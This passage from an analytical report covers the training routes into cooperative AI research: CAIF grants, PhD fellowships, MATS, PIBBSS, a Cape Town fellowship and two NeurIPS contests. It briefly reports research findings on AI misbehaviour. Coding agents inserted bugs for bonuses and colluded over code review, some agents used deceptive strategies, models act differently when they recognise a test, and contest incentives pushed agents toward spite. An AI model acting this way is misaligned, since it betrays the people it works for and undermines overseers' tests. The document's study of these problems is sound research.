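Schroeder de Witt has since become a supervisor. Two of CAIF's 2025 PhD fellows, Julia Karbing and Sumeet Ramesh Motwani, work with Schroeder de Witt and Philip Torr at Oxford. Karbing studies security and deception among agents, and Motwani reasoning and the training of language models in cooperative settings. Funding one postdoctoral post can therefore add places for students a few years later, sooner than funding one more student would.

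Some of FOCAL's students now also teach. Ratip Emin Berker, who works on cooperation when the number of agents is uncertain, was an assistant mentor on a short research fellowship in Cape Town, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF)'s *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Nathaniel Sauerberg, one of the prizewinners in Toronto, was a visiting scholar at the lab before starting a CAIF fellowship.

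After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, Oesterheld instead joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile on the website of a large alignment fellowship, describes his present work as improving how AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify. He does much of it with Anthropic. He also mentors newcomers and still lectures on cooperative AI, but his main job is no longer about how agents interact. People with this training can evidently find work in mainstream AI safety. That is reassuring for students, since cooperative AI has few posts of its own, but it also means the field may lose researchers.

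CAIF has also paid for projects in groups that already existed. The table shows some of the larger ones.

| University | Lead researchers | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Tobias Gerstenberg, Dorsa Sadigh | $500,000, 2024–2025 | How people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another |
| Washington and Berkeley | Natasha Jaques, Sergey Levine | $450,000, 2023–2025 | Cooperation and negotiation by language models |
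| Michigan | Mithun Chakraborty, Michael Wellman | $347,424, 2024–2026 | Measuring how cooperative AI agents are |
| Washington | Max Kleiman-Weiner | $293,574, 2024–2026 | Norms that emerge among self-interested agents |
| Harvard | Ariel Procaccia | $233,264, 2024–2025 | Combining many people's preferences in one AI system |
| Bonn | Wolfram Barfuss | €172,000, 2023–2025 | How agents in large groups learn to cooperate spontaneously |

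Most of this money goes to established researchers. Even the first grant in a track for early-career researchers went to an associate professor, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, for work on measuring how well AI systems can coerce others. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists the grant at 639,830 Swedish kronor. Students benefit when a professor can hire them, but the professor chooses whom to hire. Until 2024 CAIF had no regular programme that let doctoral students apply for support themselves.

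### The PhD fellowship

The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship is open to current and incoming doctoral students at any accredited university in the world. Applicants send a CV, a two-page research proposal and two reference letters. CAIF staff, with outside researchers where needed, screen the applications and fully review those that pass.

In the first round of its PhD fellowship, for 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition if the student had to pay it. The living allowance topped up a student's existing funding, so someone with a $25,000 stipend could get another $15,000. CAIF promised on its fellowship page to renew the support for as long as the doctorate lasted, but the FAQ on the same page set a limit of three years.

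The second round was less generous. The Cooperative AI Foundation reserved the top-up for "a number of exceptional candidates", set a firm limit of three years, and no longer listed tuition in its description of the award. The foundation calls these candidates Scholars and says they ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three of the 240. A Scholar with no other income could get $120,000 over three years, and one with a $25,000 stipend could get $45,000.

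The other fellows get annual budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, as well as travel to CAIF's events and contact with its researchers and advisers. *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, a notice on an effective altruism website, also mentions early access to the latest AI models where available. These benefits are useful to someone who already has a place and a stipend, but they wouldn't enable anyone without an income to do a doctorate.

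| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 177 | 240 | Open until 20 December 2026 |
| Fellows chosen | 16 | 14 | Not yet known |
| Share accepted | 9.0% | 5.8% | Not yet known |

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) reports 177 applications in *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Tilli's summary of CAIF's impact report gives 150 for the same round, which would make the acceptance rate 10.7%. The higher figure is probably more accurate. When CAIF announced the 2026 fellows, it reported a 35% increase in applications, which fits a rise from 177 to 240, whereas a rise from 150 to 240 would be 60%.

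The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship has become harder to get, and it may soon attract more applicants from elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has funded doctoral students in AI safety and governance since 2021, isn't accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders its programme, according to its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's new call, *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, again offers budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing.

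CAIF defines the subject fairly strictly. Proposals about agents that all share one goal are much less likely to score well, and the foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. It also prefers problems that could affect very large numbers of people to narrower ones, such as coordination between self-driving cars. Students can change their plans and keep the support if they stay within cooperative AI. This condition may influence a student's career more than the money does, because doctoral students have many chances to drift into another subject.

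The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists fellows from quite different disciplines. Aashiq Muhamed of Carnegie Mellon plans to look inside AI models for the mechanisms that drive collusion, instead of relying on the models' behavior. Dhara Yu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, studies how agents solve coordination problems by developing social norms. Prerna Ravi of MIT investigates how AI could help groups of people deliberate and reach agreement. Matīss Apinis, another of the Toronto prizewinners, has tested how language models reason about the kind of choice on which evidential and causal decision theory disagree. One fellow will build a test environment with decoy agents that try to tempt others into colluding.

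Many of the fellows had close links with the field before CAIF chose them. Nine of the 30 fellows in the two rounds (six of 16 in 2025 and three of 14 in 2026) name a supervisor whose work CAIF has funded. Chandler Smith, a 2025 fellow, was already a research engineer at CAIF. Alistair Letcher, who joined Foerster's group and became a 2026 fellow, had published an important paper on opponent shaping in 2019. These links don't suggest unfairness, since strong applicants tend to come from strong groups, but most of these people would probably have worked on cooperative AI anyway.

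The fellowship is more likely to change the plans of people who haven't started a doctorate. At least six of the 30 were in that position when CAIF announced their awards. Joseph Bejjani, for instance, was finishing a bachelor's degree at Harvard, where he had simulated more than 60,000 interacting agents. Someone at that stage can still choose a supervisor and a subject, and the fellowship gives them a reason to choose cooperative AI.

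Five of the 30, including Smith and Sauerberg, had also been through MATS, the alignment fellowship where Oesterheld mentors. Others worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is known mainly for alignment research. The academic route into cooperative AI therefore partly overlaps with alignment training, though a student could go from a first game theory course to a doctorate without taking an alignment course.

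### Is this still about advanced AI?

A sceptic could accept that these students are well trained but doubt that they work on the right problems. Game theorists usually begin with a few players, known payoffs and a clear list of options. Interactions between advanced AI agents may have none of these. Program equilibrium also assumes that rivals will show each other their code, which companies normally keep secret. Traders, for example, would lose money if competitors could read their algorithms.

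CAIF partly shares this concern. It tells fellowship applicants that theory with very restrictive assumptions, for example, may reveal nothing about real advanced systems. Conitzer and Oesterheld also acknowledge that program equilibrium describes what Alice and Bob should submit but not how an AI agent could learn to act that way by itself.

It is sometimes reasonable to assume open code. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with an AI system that decides how to spend its last $10,000. Both funds value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town at 3 units and a dollar spent on cleaning the other town at zero. If both clean their own towns, each gets 30,000 units. If both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000, but a fund that cleans its town while the other spends on global warming gets 50,000, which makes this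 another prisoner's dilemma. The funds might well publish their code, because donors want to see how their money is spent, and a program like Oesterheld's could then help each fund get 40,000.

Language models have also brought the theory closer to practice. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating the instructions a person gives a language model as the program and the model as the machine that runs it. Alice could then show Bob her assistant's instructions without revealing how the model works inside. Oesterheld calls this a case of partial information and thinks it deserves more research, partly because there may be fewer bad equilibria when agents know less about each other.

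Researchers have begun to test models in such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models predict what other programs would do and submit programs of their own. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some simply maximised the model's own payoff, and some were deceptive. Kleiman-Weiner's group at the University of Washington has a CAIF grant. Teaching has also moved towards language models. About 13 of the 19 papers on Larson's list involve them, including two of the four in the weeks on cooperation and strategic reasoning, where one might expect only game theory.

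 A third, about Diplomacy, combines a language model with a separate system for planning moves.

A student can put a current language model into a textbook dilemma and learn little about more advanced AI. Game theory is more helpful when it identifies something worth testing. Oesterheld's program, for example, works only if its partner can't tell a simulation from the real game. A partner that could tell would hold back in every simulation, grab in the real game and get 5 each time. Some language models already behave differently when they recognise a test, so the program could fail with them even if the mathematics is correct. Researchers would have to measure how often models recognise the simulation, which takes experience with real models as well as game theory.

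The balance between the two skills may shift further as AI takes over some of the mathematics. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory (2026)* covers eight programs, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and proves what happens when any two of them play each other. A computer checked every proof, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote some of them. Doctoral students may soon spend less time on proofs like these and more on deciding which assumptions about AI agents are realistic enough to base proofs on.

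## Fellowships run with alignment organisations

Someone who has just finished a reading course may want to try research for a few months before starting a doctorate, which takes years. Short fellowships make this possible by providing a mentor, a project and money to live on. CAIF has paid for places in two existing AI safety programmes, MATS and PIBBSS, and in 2026 it supported a new one in Cape Town. In all three, people train in cooperative AI through organisations with a wider interest in AI safety.

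| | MATS | PIBBSS | Cape Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks in autumn 2026, plus 6 to 12 months for some | 3 months | 3 months |
| Support | $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel and computing | Fully funded | $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights |
| Fellows | 120 planned for summer 2026, in all subjects | Up to 6 in cooperative AI in 2025 | 10 in 2026 |
| CAIF's part | Sponsored two scholars in 2024–2025 | Supports the cooperative AI track | Funding, research oversight and a mentor |

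### Two scholars at MATS

MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, matches newcomers with established researchers in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, applicants first choose broad tracks and then apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Some mentors add interviews or tests. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager. In recent rounds, about 80% of those who applied for an extension after the main programme got one.

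The Cooperative AI Foundation reports in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* that it spent $34,147 to sponsor two scholars, Jinyeop Song and Zora Che, or about $17,000 each. Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington mentored them.

Che studied how accurately language models judge their own knowledge and predict what others know. Understanding other agents is one of the four things that Dafoe and colleagues thought cooperation needs, so her project fits the field well. Song developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has, because agents that seek power could be dangerous. Power-seeking is a standard worry in alignment, and Song could probably have done the same work without a sponsor interested in cooperation. Both were in the extension phase by July 2025 and hoped to publish.

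### How much of MATS is about several agents?

Two sponsored places are few compared with the 120 fellows and 100 mentors in MATS's *Summer 2026* plans, but fellows in other streams also study how AI systems interact. MATS once listed cooperative AI as a separate research area with two mentors, Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford and Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk. DiGiovanni wanted fellows who knew enough mathematics and game theory to follow papers such as the one he wrote with Jesse Clifton on safe Pareto improvements, and BlueDot's alignment course wouldn't have prepared them for that.

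None of MATS's seven current tracks is for cooperative AI. Interpretability doesn't have its own track either, so this isn't necessarily a demotion. MATS defines its largest track, Empirical, by its method of running experiments on real models. Applicants to that track need to be good at machine-learning engineering, whichever problem they want to study.

Fellows' end-of-programme posters give a rough idea of how common the subject is. MATS (2025) listed 71 research posters for that summer, and six of them, or 8%, were mainly about interactions between agents. Lewis Hammond of CAIF mentored one on how stronger language models exploit weaker ones in negotiations. Another team simulated code reviews in which agents could earn bonuses by introducing bugs. The agents did so at rates from 6.6% for GPT-5 to 62.9% for Gemini, and those that did began sending their code to one another for review.

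A third poster, presented by Advait Yadav, was about failures in groups of language-model agents, including the ways openness can backfire. Yadav continued in this area with Black and Sourbut in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, where they examined whether agents help each other when told to, if they lose nothing by helping.

The posters' share of 8% is about twice the largest share of required reading that BlueDot's alignment courses ever devoted to the subject. The two figures measure different things, and at least two of the six posters were about teams of coding agents that would presumably work for one employer. Even so, alignment fellows seem to do more research on multi-agent problems than one would expect from alignment courses.

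The next winter's fellows presented 54 posters, which MATS (2026) sorted into six categories, none for multi-agent work. One project proposed a framework for research on multi-agent security. Another analysed public discussion of AI and found that both companies and researchers heavily neglect multi-agent risks. This finding, from fellows in a general alignment programme, supports CAIF's own claim of neglect.

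Richard Ngo, who compiled the original alignment syllabus, has moved towards cooperative AI. As a MATS mentor, he describes his focus as multi-agent intelligence and looks for fellows with strong mathematics to help him build a theory of coalitional agency. In a stream called AI Village, fellows can observe what current AI agents do when they work together on real tasks for long periods. Applicants who want to work on cooperation can find suitable mentors at MATS, but have to look for them one by one.

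### The cooperative AI track at PIBBSS

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits people from fields such as evolutionary biology and neuroscience who might bring new ideas to AI safety. With CAIF's support, it created a cooperative AI track for its 2025 fellowship. The fellows on this track did everything together with the general group.

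PIBBSS also offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant, so it evidently didn't expect enough good candidates to apply on their own. It had little time to find them, since it announced the track on 9 January and closed applications on 26 January.

CAIF's account of the partnership names one fellow, Aron Vallinder, whose mentor was Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind. They wanted to know whether cooperation can develop in a population of language-model agents as people keep replacing the less successful ones.

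### Does generosity spread?

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play the Donor Game. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, can give away any part of what it has, and the other receives double that amount. The agents then swap roles and change partners. No two agents meet twice, so no agent can repay a gift directly.

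A donor that considers only the current round keeps everything. If all donors do this, the average stays at 10 units. If all donors give everything away, total wealth grows by half in the first round and doubles in each later one, so the average after 12 rounds is 30,720 units.

Strangers can have a reason to be generous if others reward them for it, which biologists and economists call indirect reciprocity. In the simplest version, donors give only to agents that have been generous to others. Let b be the benefit of a gift to the recipient, c the amount the donor gives up, and q the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. Free riders can't take over if qb > c. In the experiment, b was twice c, so donors needed to know the record more than half the time. They always saw the recipient's last donation, except in the first round, when there was none.

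But this rule has a weakness. If Alice's assistant refuses to give to a stingy agent, and the next donor sees only that it gave nothing, that donor may treat her assistant as stingy too. Agents that give to everybody avoid this risk, but once they are common, free riders can do well again. A more stable rule lets donors refuse stingy agents without losing their own good reputation, but it requires the next donor to know how the refused agent had behaved. Vallinder and Hughes therefore showed donors a chain of up to three past donations, starting with the recipient's last gift, then the gift that its partner in that round had made one round earlier, and so on.

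Before playing, each agent wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. After the game, the six agents with the most resources stayed, and six new agents wrote strategies based on the survivors' strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole process five times for each of three models. Every group consisted of copies of a single model.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
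|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the share given, per generation, in the model's best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Encounters with punishment, where donors had the option | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |
| Effect of that option on average resources | Higher | Much lower | Little change |

Only the Claude groups became clearly more cooperative on average. In sample strategies, Claude's opening donation rose from 40% in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%. Claude's later strategy was also far more elaborate, with separate weights for each donation in the chain and a reduced gift for anyone who had given less than 24%. The agent also planned to be more generous near the end of the game, which was useless because nobody had told it how long the game would last.

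In the version with punishment, a donor could give up some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents used this so often that they made their groups poorer. Claude agents hardly ever used it but did better when it was available. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to help them, although with five runs the improvement could be partly luck.

Cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs, so Vallinder and Hughes's claim that it evolved reliably is too strong. The first generation gave 44% and 47% on average in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs to start above some threshold of generosity. That is plausible, but the three successful runs would have the three highest starting levels one time in ten even if the starting level made no difference.

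Average wealth also magnifies differences, because gifts build on one another. If every agent always gave away half, the average would reach about 394 units, little more than 1% of the maximum. A modest difference in generosity between two models can therefore look very large in the final scores.

When donors had less information about reputation, seeing only the recipient's last donation, cooperation developed less strongly with Claude and not at all with Gemini. This may help explain why Willis and colleagues, whose simulated agents were anonymous, found a drift towards selfishness. The models and games also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But designers can decide what agents find out about one another, so this may be a way to encourage cooperation.

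Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since replaced these models, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking today. The experiment also did not test mixed groups. Alice's and Bob's assistants may well come from different companies, and a generous Claude agent might do badly among agents that give 6%.

Still, this was a very well-chosen fellowship project. Vallinder and Hughes released their code, and at the prices they report, the 15 main runs cost about $86, so someone without a laboratory could afford them.

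CAIF's share of the credit is less clear. Vallinder and Hughes published their paper in December 2024, a month before PIBBSS announced the cooperative AI track. Vallinder thanks PIBBSS and Longview Philanthropy for financial support but doesn't mention CAIF. CAIF may have supported the work before the track had a name, or it may be counting a project that PIBBSS would have hosted anyway.

### Ten fellows in Cape Town

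The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran from January to April 2026, was the first of these programmes devoted entirely to cooperative AI. AI Safety South Africa ran it with CAIF, Principles of Intelligence and the University of Cape Town, using the PIBBSS fellowship's method. The UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) invited people at any career stage, including outstanding undergraduates, to apply for 12 places.

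More than 1,000 people applied, and ten became fellows, from countries including South Africa, Sudan, China, India and Brazil. The Cooperative AI Foundation puts the acceptance rate at about 1 in 100. More than ten of the applicants were probably good enough, although an open call always attracts some people with little chance of a place.

Money was the tighter limit. In a 2025 appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, AI Safety South Africa said it had funding for only six fellows. It considered this too few for them to learn much from one another and hoped for 12 to 15. It budgeted about $20,500 per fellow, of which 46% was for the living allowance, 10% for accommodation, 9% for research managers' pay and 2% for computing. The published breakdown had no item for paying mentors. In autumn 2026, MATS gave each fellow a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or roughly $18,000 over ten weeks,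 which is nearly the whole planned cost of a fellow in Cape Town.

CAIF pledged $100,000 on condition that the organisers found another $35,000, though they expected CAIF to drop the condition. At the planned cost per fellow, the pledge would pay for almost five fellows, about half of the final group. The same amount wouldn't fully support one of CAIF's doctoral Scholars for three years if the student had no other income. Short fellowships therefore let more people try the field for the same money, but fellows have to look for their next position after three months.

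Mentors included Vincent Conitzer, Tan Zhi Xuan, Kleiman-Weiner and Hammond. Among the projects CAIF describes, Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for studying whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a discussion. Omer Abead designed a test of whether agents can identify when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents.

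Akash Kundu worked on similarity-based cooperation, in which each agent learns roughly how similar the other is to itself, without reading its code, and holds back only if they are similar enough. If Bob submits an assistant that always grabs, Alice's assistant detects the difference and grabs too, so Bob gets 1 instead of 3. The program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself stops cooperating if the other's code has one extra space. Similarity-based cooperation avoids this problem because the space would hardly change how similar the two are.

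More than 80 guests came to the closing presentations, and the fellows' posters are online. The organisers call the fellowship a great success, but it ended too recently for anyone to judge its effect on careers. The fellowship also brought the subject to other local researchers. In March, the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University held a workshop with AI Safety South Africa on AI safety, governance and cooperative AI. The next fellowship in the city, which PIBBSS advertised for November 2026 to February 2027, is on AI safety in general.

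### The Center on Long-Term Risk

People worried about conflict between AI systems could also enter the field through the Center on Long-Term Risk, the organisation behind Clifton's agenda and DiGiovanni's research. The center aims to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale, and severe conflict between powerful AI systems is one possible cause. Fellows in its *Summer Research Fellowship* spend eight weeks on their own projects as part of the center's team. The fellowship is open even to undergraduates and some high school students, and most of the researchers the center hired over a four-year period had been fellows first.

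The fellowship has therefore been a route into an organisation that works on failures of cooperation, but it is harder to tell how many fellows studied such failures themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk asked for empirical AI safety research motivated by s-risks in *Summer Research Fellowship 2025*, and again described the subject as reducing suffering and related technical work in *Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. Someone could fit either description without studying how agents bargain. The center probably provided early training for part of the field, especially the part on threats and commitment, but it selected people for their interest in reducing suffering rather than in cooperation.

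### Did fellows come from alignment courses?

The best evidence linking the Cape Town fellowship to alignment courses is the background of the people who ran it. Tegan Green, who worked on events, was a facilitator for BlueDot and had completed CAIF's online course. Imaan Khadir, who worked on operations, had been a teaching fellow for BlueDot's governance course and had led operations for two AI Safety Fundamentals courses in South Africa, each with more than 100 participants. Some of those participants may have applied for the fellowship, but they could account for only a small part of its more than 1,000 applications from around the world.

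PIBBSS probably depends less on alignment courses, because it looks for people trained in other disciplines. MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety either, though its applicants have all at least heard of alignment.

Some people work in both alignment and cooperative AI. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, from ERA, another AI safety fellowship, includes Chris Leong, who had facilitated courses for BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety and attended CAIF's summer school. He then worked on AI advisers that could help people make wiser decisions. Aashiq Muhamed, the CAIF doctoral fellow who plans to look for collusion inside AI models, spent the summer of 2025 at MATS studying the inner workings of reasoning models. Interpretability is one of the subjects alignment courses teach most thoroughly, so at least some of what they teach is directly useful in cooperative AI.

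## Contests as a way into the field

The Cape Town fellowship rejected about 99% of applicants. An open contest doesn't have to turn anyone away, because people work on their own computers in their own time, and the organisers judge what they build instead of their CVs. CAIF has helped organise two contests at the NeurIPS conference, Melting Pot in 2023 and Concordia in 2024, both with Google DeepMind and university researchers.

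The Melting Pot contest, hosted on the platform AIcrowd, was easy to enter. Newcomers could download a starter kit, train a basic agent and submit up to two versions a day. They could follow their results on a public leaderboard and find teammates on a forum. The top three teams won $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. CAIF also invited top performers to co-author a paper on the contest, which may be worth more than the money to someone hoping to start a doctorate. Nine contestants became co-authors.

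| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What people built | Agents for four simple video games | One agent, run on a language model, for scenes in text |
| Entries | 672 submissions from 117 teams | 878 submission attempts by 197 people |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |
| Scenarios kept back for the final | 51 | 14 |
| Prizes | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Support on offer | Up to $50,000 for computing, $10,000 for travel | The same |

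A contest can introduce someone to the field and give them a first research project at the same time. It doesn't provide a supervisor, and contestants learn only as much about cooperation as they need to score well.

### Cooperating with strangers

One of the four Melting Pot games is Clean Up, in which seven players eat apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player would rather eat while the others clean. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams could train their agents in the games for as long as they liked, but not with the players they would meet in the final.

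These strangers were bots that the organisers had trained. Some always cooperated, some took turns at cleaning, and some followed grim trigger, cooperating until another player defected and then defecting for good. In some scenarios a team's agents outnumbered the strangers and had to keep cooperation going when outsiders arrived. In others they were the minority and had to fit in with unfamiliar customs.

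The organisers published 22 scenarios for practice and kept back 51 for the final, though for ten days teams could see how they scored on 12 of the 51. A team's score in a scenario was

s = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst),

where R is the average number of points its own agents earned, and R_worst and R_best are the results of the worst and best agents from earlier research. If those had earned 20 and 60 points, a team whose agents earned 50 would score 0.75. The organisers averaged the scores within each game and then across the four games. Eight of the 23 final teams scored above 1, so they did better than the best earlier agents.

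This formula's weakness is that R leaves out the strangers' scores. Suppose two teammates and a trusting stranger play the game in Alice and Bob's table, each pair once. If everybody holds back, all three get 6. If the teammates hold back with each other but grab from the stranger, each teammate gets 3 + 5 = 8 and the stranger gets nothing. The team's score rises from 6 to 8, while the total for all three falls from 18 to 16.

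The winning team did something similar. It wrote rules by hand for each game instead of training its agents, and included ways for them to recognise one another. In Clean Up, the agents lined up along the west wall at the start. In a game about territory, they fired a particular beam as a greeting and treated any player who didn't return it as a stranger. Trivedi and colleagues show a scene from the territory game in which two agents from one team kill the only stranger and then share the land. High-scoring teams often left the strangers with low scores, and this was worst among teams that used hand-written rules.

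Another problem was that averaging scores across games let teams win by excelling in a few games and doing very badly in others, as the top two teams did. For example, a team with scores of 2, 2, 0.2 and 0.2 averages 1.1 and beats a team that scores 1 in every game.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later used the results to estimate how good each entry was at different kinds of cooperation. The top entries tended to do well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to who had built the most cooperative agent, though it may still have been a good guide to talent, since finding the gap between what organisers measure and what they want takes skill. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should rank teams game by game and also measure how well the strangers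 do.

### Haggling, strikes and village alliances

For Concordia, the organisers replaced the video games with scenes in ordinary language. A program called the game master described a situation, each agent wrote what it would try to do, and the game master determined the result. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends tried to agree on a pub, workers decided whether to strike, and village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders. In the fifth kind of scene, contestants on a reality show talked and then played the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

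All the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, which determined what the agent remembered and what it considered before acting. This kept teams with more money from winning by using a better model. The teams were still unequal in other ways, since 14 of the 20 that answered a survey afterwards felt held back by a lack of computing power.

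The published analysis is *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a scenario, to 1, the highest. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenes that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main ability separating the best agents from a simple "rational agent" that the organisers supplied for comparison. The lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

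Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with an agent that looked for common ground among the others while considering its own expected profit. The runner-up's agent first worked out the rules of the situation and what the other agents were like, then asked the model to act as a trusted adviser who knew game theory. The third-place agent rated each option's potential loss from 0 to 10 and chose the option with the lowest score.

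Many agents lost track of their goals or acted selfishly, and contestants often saw an agent say one thing and do another. Smith and colleagues attribute much of this to the language model, Gemma 2, which was small even in 2024. These failures are therefore weak evidence about the agents people use now.

The ranking was also unstable. In the first stage, agents played mainly with the organisers' characters. The top five then played one another and the rational agent. The first-stage leader finished last of these six on Elo, the rating system used in chess, and Cha's agent rose from fourth to first. The leader had been only 24 points ahead of Cha's agent, so it would be expected to take about 53% of the wins between them, and its lead may have been mostly luck. The Cooperative AI Foundation reported in *Concordia Contest* that 15 of the 25 entries had beaten its best comparison agent, but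 Smith and colleagues found that only five were better than the rational agent by more than chance could easily explain.

Programming skill seems to have mattered more than theory. In the survey, people who rated themselves as good programmers tended to finish higher (a correlation of −0.81 with final rank, where 1 is best). Knowledge of game theory had a correlation of +0.20, which would mean slightly worse finishes, but with 20 teams at most that is indistinguishable from zero. Contests may therefore attract capable engineers who still need the grounding that CAIF's online course provides.

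### When a rival's loss counts as a win

A ranking can also give people a reason to build agents that harm others. In July 2026, Caspar Oesterheld described this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

Suppose Alice and Bob are the only two entrants in a contest, and their agents play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. If both submit Copycat, the tit-for-tat rule, they tie with 30 points each. If Alice instead submits an agent that always defects, it gets 5 points in the first round and Bob's Copycat gets 0. Both agents get 1 point in each of the other nine rounds, so Alice wins the prize by 14 to 9. Her switch lowers her own score by 16 points but Bob's by 21. Only the difference between their scores decides the winner, so taking a point from Bob is worth as much to her as earning one.

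In this game the trick stops working once a third person enters with Copycat. Alice's agent then gets 28 in total, and each Copycat gets 9 + 30 = 39. Copycat also did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, which had many entrants. Oesterheld thinks spite matters little in simple contests like these, because an agent can't hurt its opponents without losing many points itself.

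More complex games may let players harm an opponent while giving up fewer points themselves. Oesterheld imagines that an agent sometimes gets a chance to make its opponent lose 100 points, undetected and without losing any of its own. An agent that cared only about its own points would have no reason to do this, but one that cared about rank would always do it, and would even give up a point or so for the chance.

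Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the entrants into two groups at random. Each agent plays only against agents from the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. If Alice and Carol are in one group and Bob and Dan in the other, Alice's agent plays against Bob's and Dan's, but her only rival for the prize is Carol. Lowering Bob's score by 100 points no longer helps Alice, and giving up a point to do it could lose her the prize.

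This remedy yields less information. With 40 entrants, each agent meets 20 opponents instead of 39, so its score depends more on which ones it happened to meet. Outsiders could also undo the remedy by running all the published agents against one another and announcing an overall winner. Organisers could prevent this by publishing less, but then other researchers would learn less from the contest.

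Dividing the entrants wouldn't have helped with Melting Pot, where teams' agents met only the organisers' bots. The agents harmed the bots because doing so earned points and the bots' losses didn't count. Spite was more likely in the Concordia final, where five entries and the rational agent played one another, but splitting only five finalists into two groups wouldn't have revealed much. One Concordia team described its agent as manipulating how opponents reasoned in a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the organisers had built most scenes so that agents would do best by finding mutual gains.

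The problem matters beyond the prizes because other researchers may copy a winning design. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as a desire to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, and explain how it might lead to catastrophic conflict between AI systems. An agent built to climb a ranking needn't have that desire, but it could behave in much the same way.

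### What a contest costs and who stays

CAIF gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $134,175 for the Melting Pot contest. The cost per team depends on which teams one counts.

| | Number | Grant divided by number |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 672 | $200 |
| Teams, as CAIF counts them | 117 | $1,147 |
| Teams that submitted agents in the development phase | 73 | $1,838 |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | $5,834 |

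The grant may not have covered everything. If the prizes and all the money offered for computing and travel were additional to it, the total would be about $204,000, or $1,745 for each of the 117 teams, before counting staff time at CAIF and Google DeepMind. For Concordia, the prizes and the $33,000 that contestants received for computing come to $1,720 per final team, excluding the cost of running the contest.

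By comparison, CAIF paid about $17,000 for each scholar it sponsored at MATS. A contest costs far less per person, particularly as a team could have up to ten members, but a MATS scholar gets a mentor and months of paid research. It would be better to compare the cost of each additional researcher who stays in the field, but nobody has published those figures.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) main goal for Concordia was to build a community of researchers. In the foundation's impact report, Tilli gives the number of participants and submissions but not what the participants did next, which is a serious gap given that goal. CAIF's blog lists no new contest between the Concordia results in March 2025 and September 2026, so people who enjoyed the first two contests had no obvious next one to enter.

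The contests reached people outside the usual university groups. Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel, who came second in Concordia, had no affiliation, and Hyeonggeun Yun, who came third, worked for a company. One team brought together staff of the Colombian bank Bancolombia and researchers from the Universidad de los Andes.

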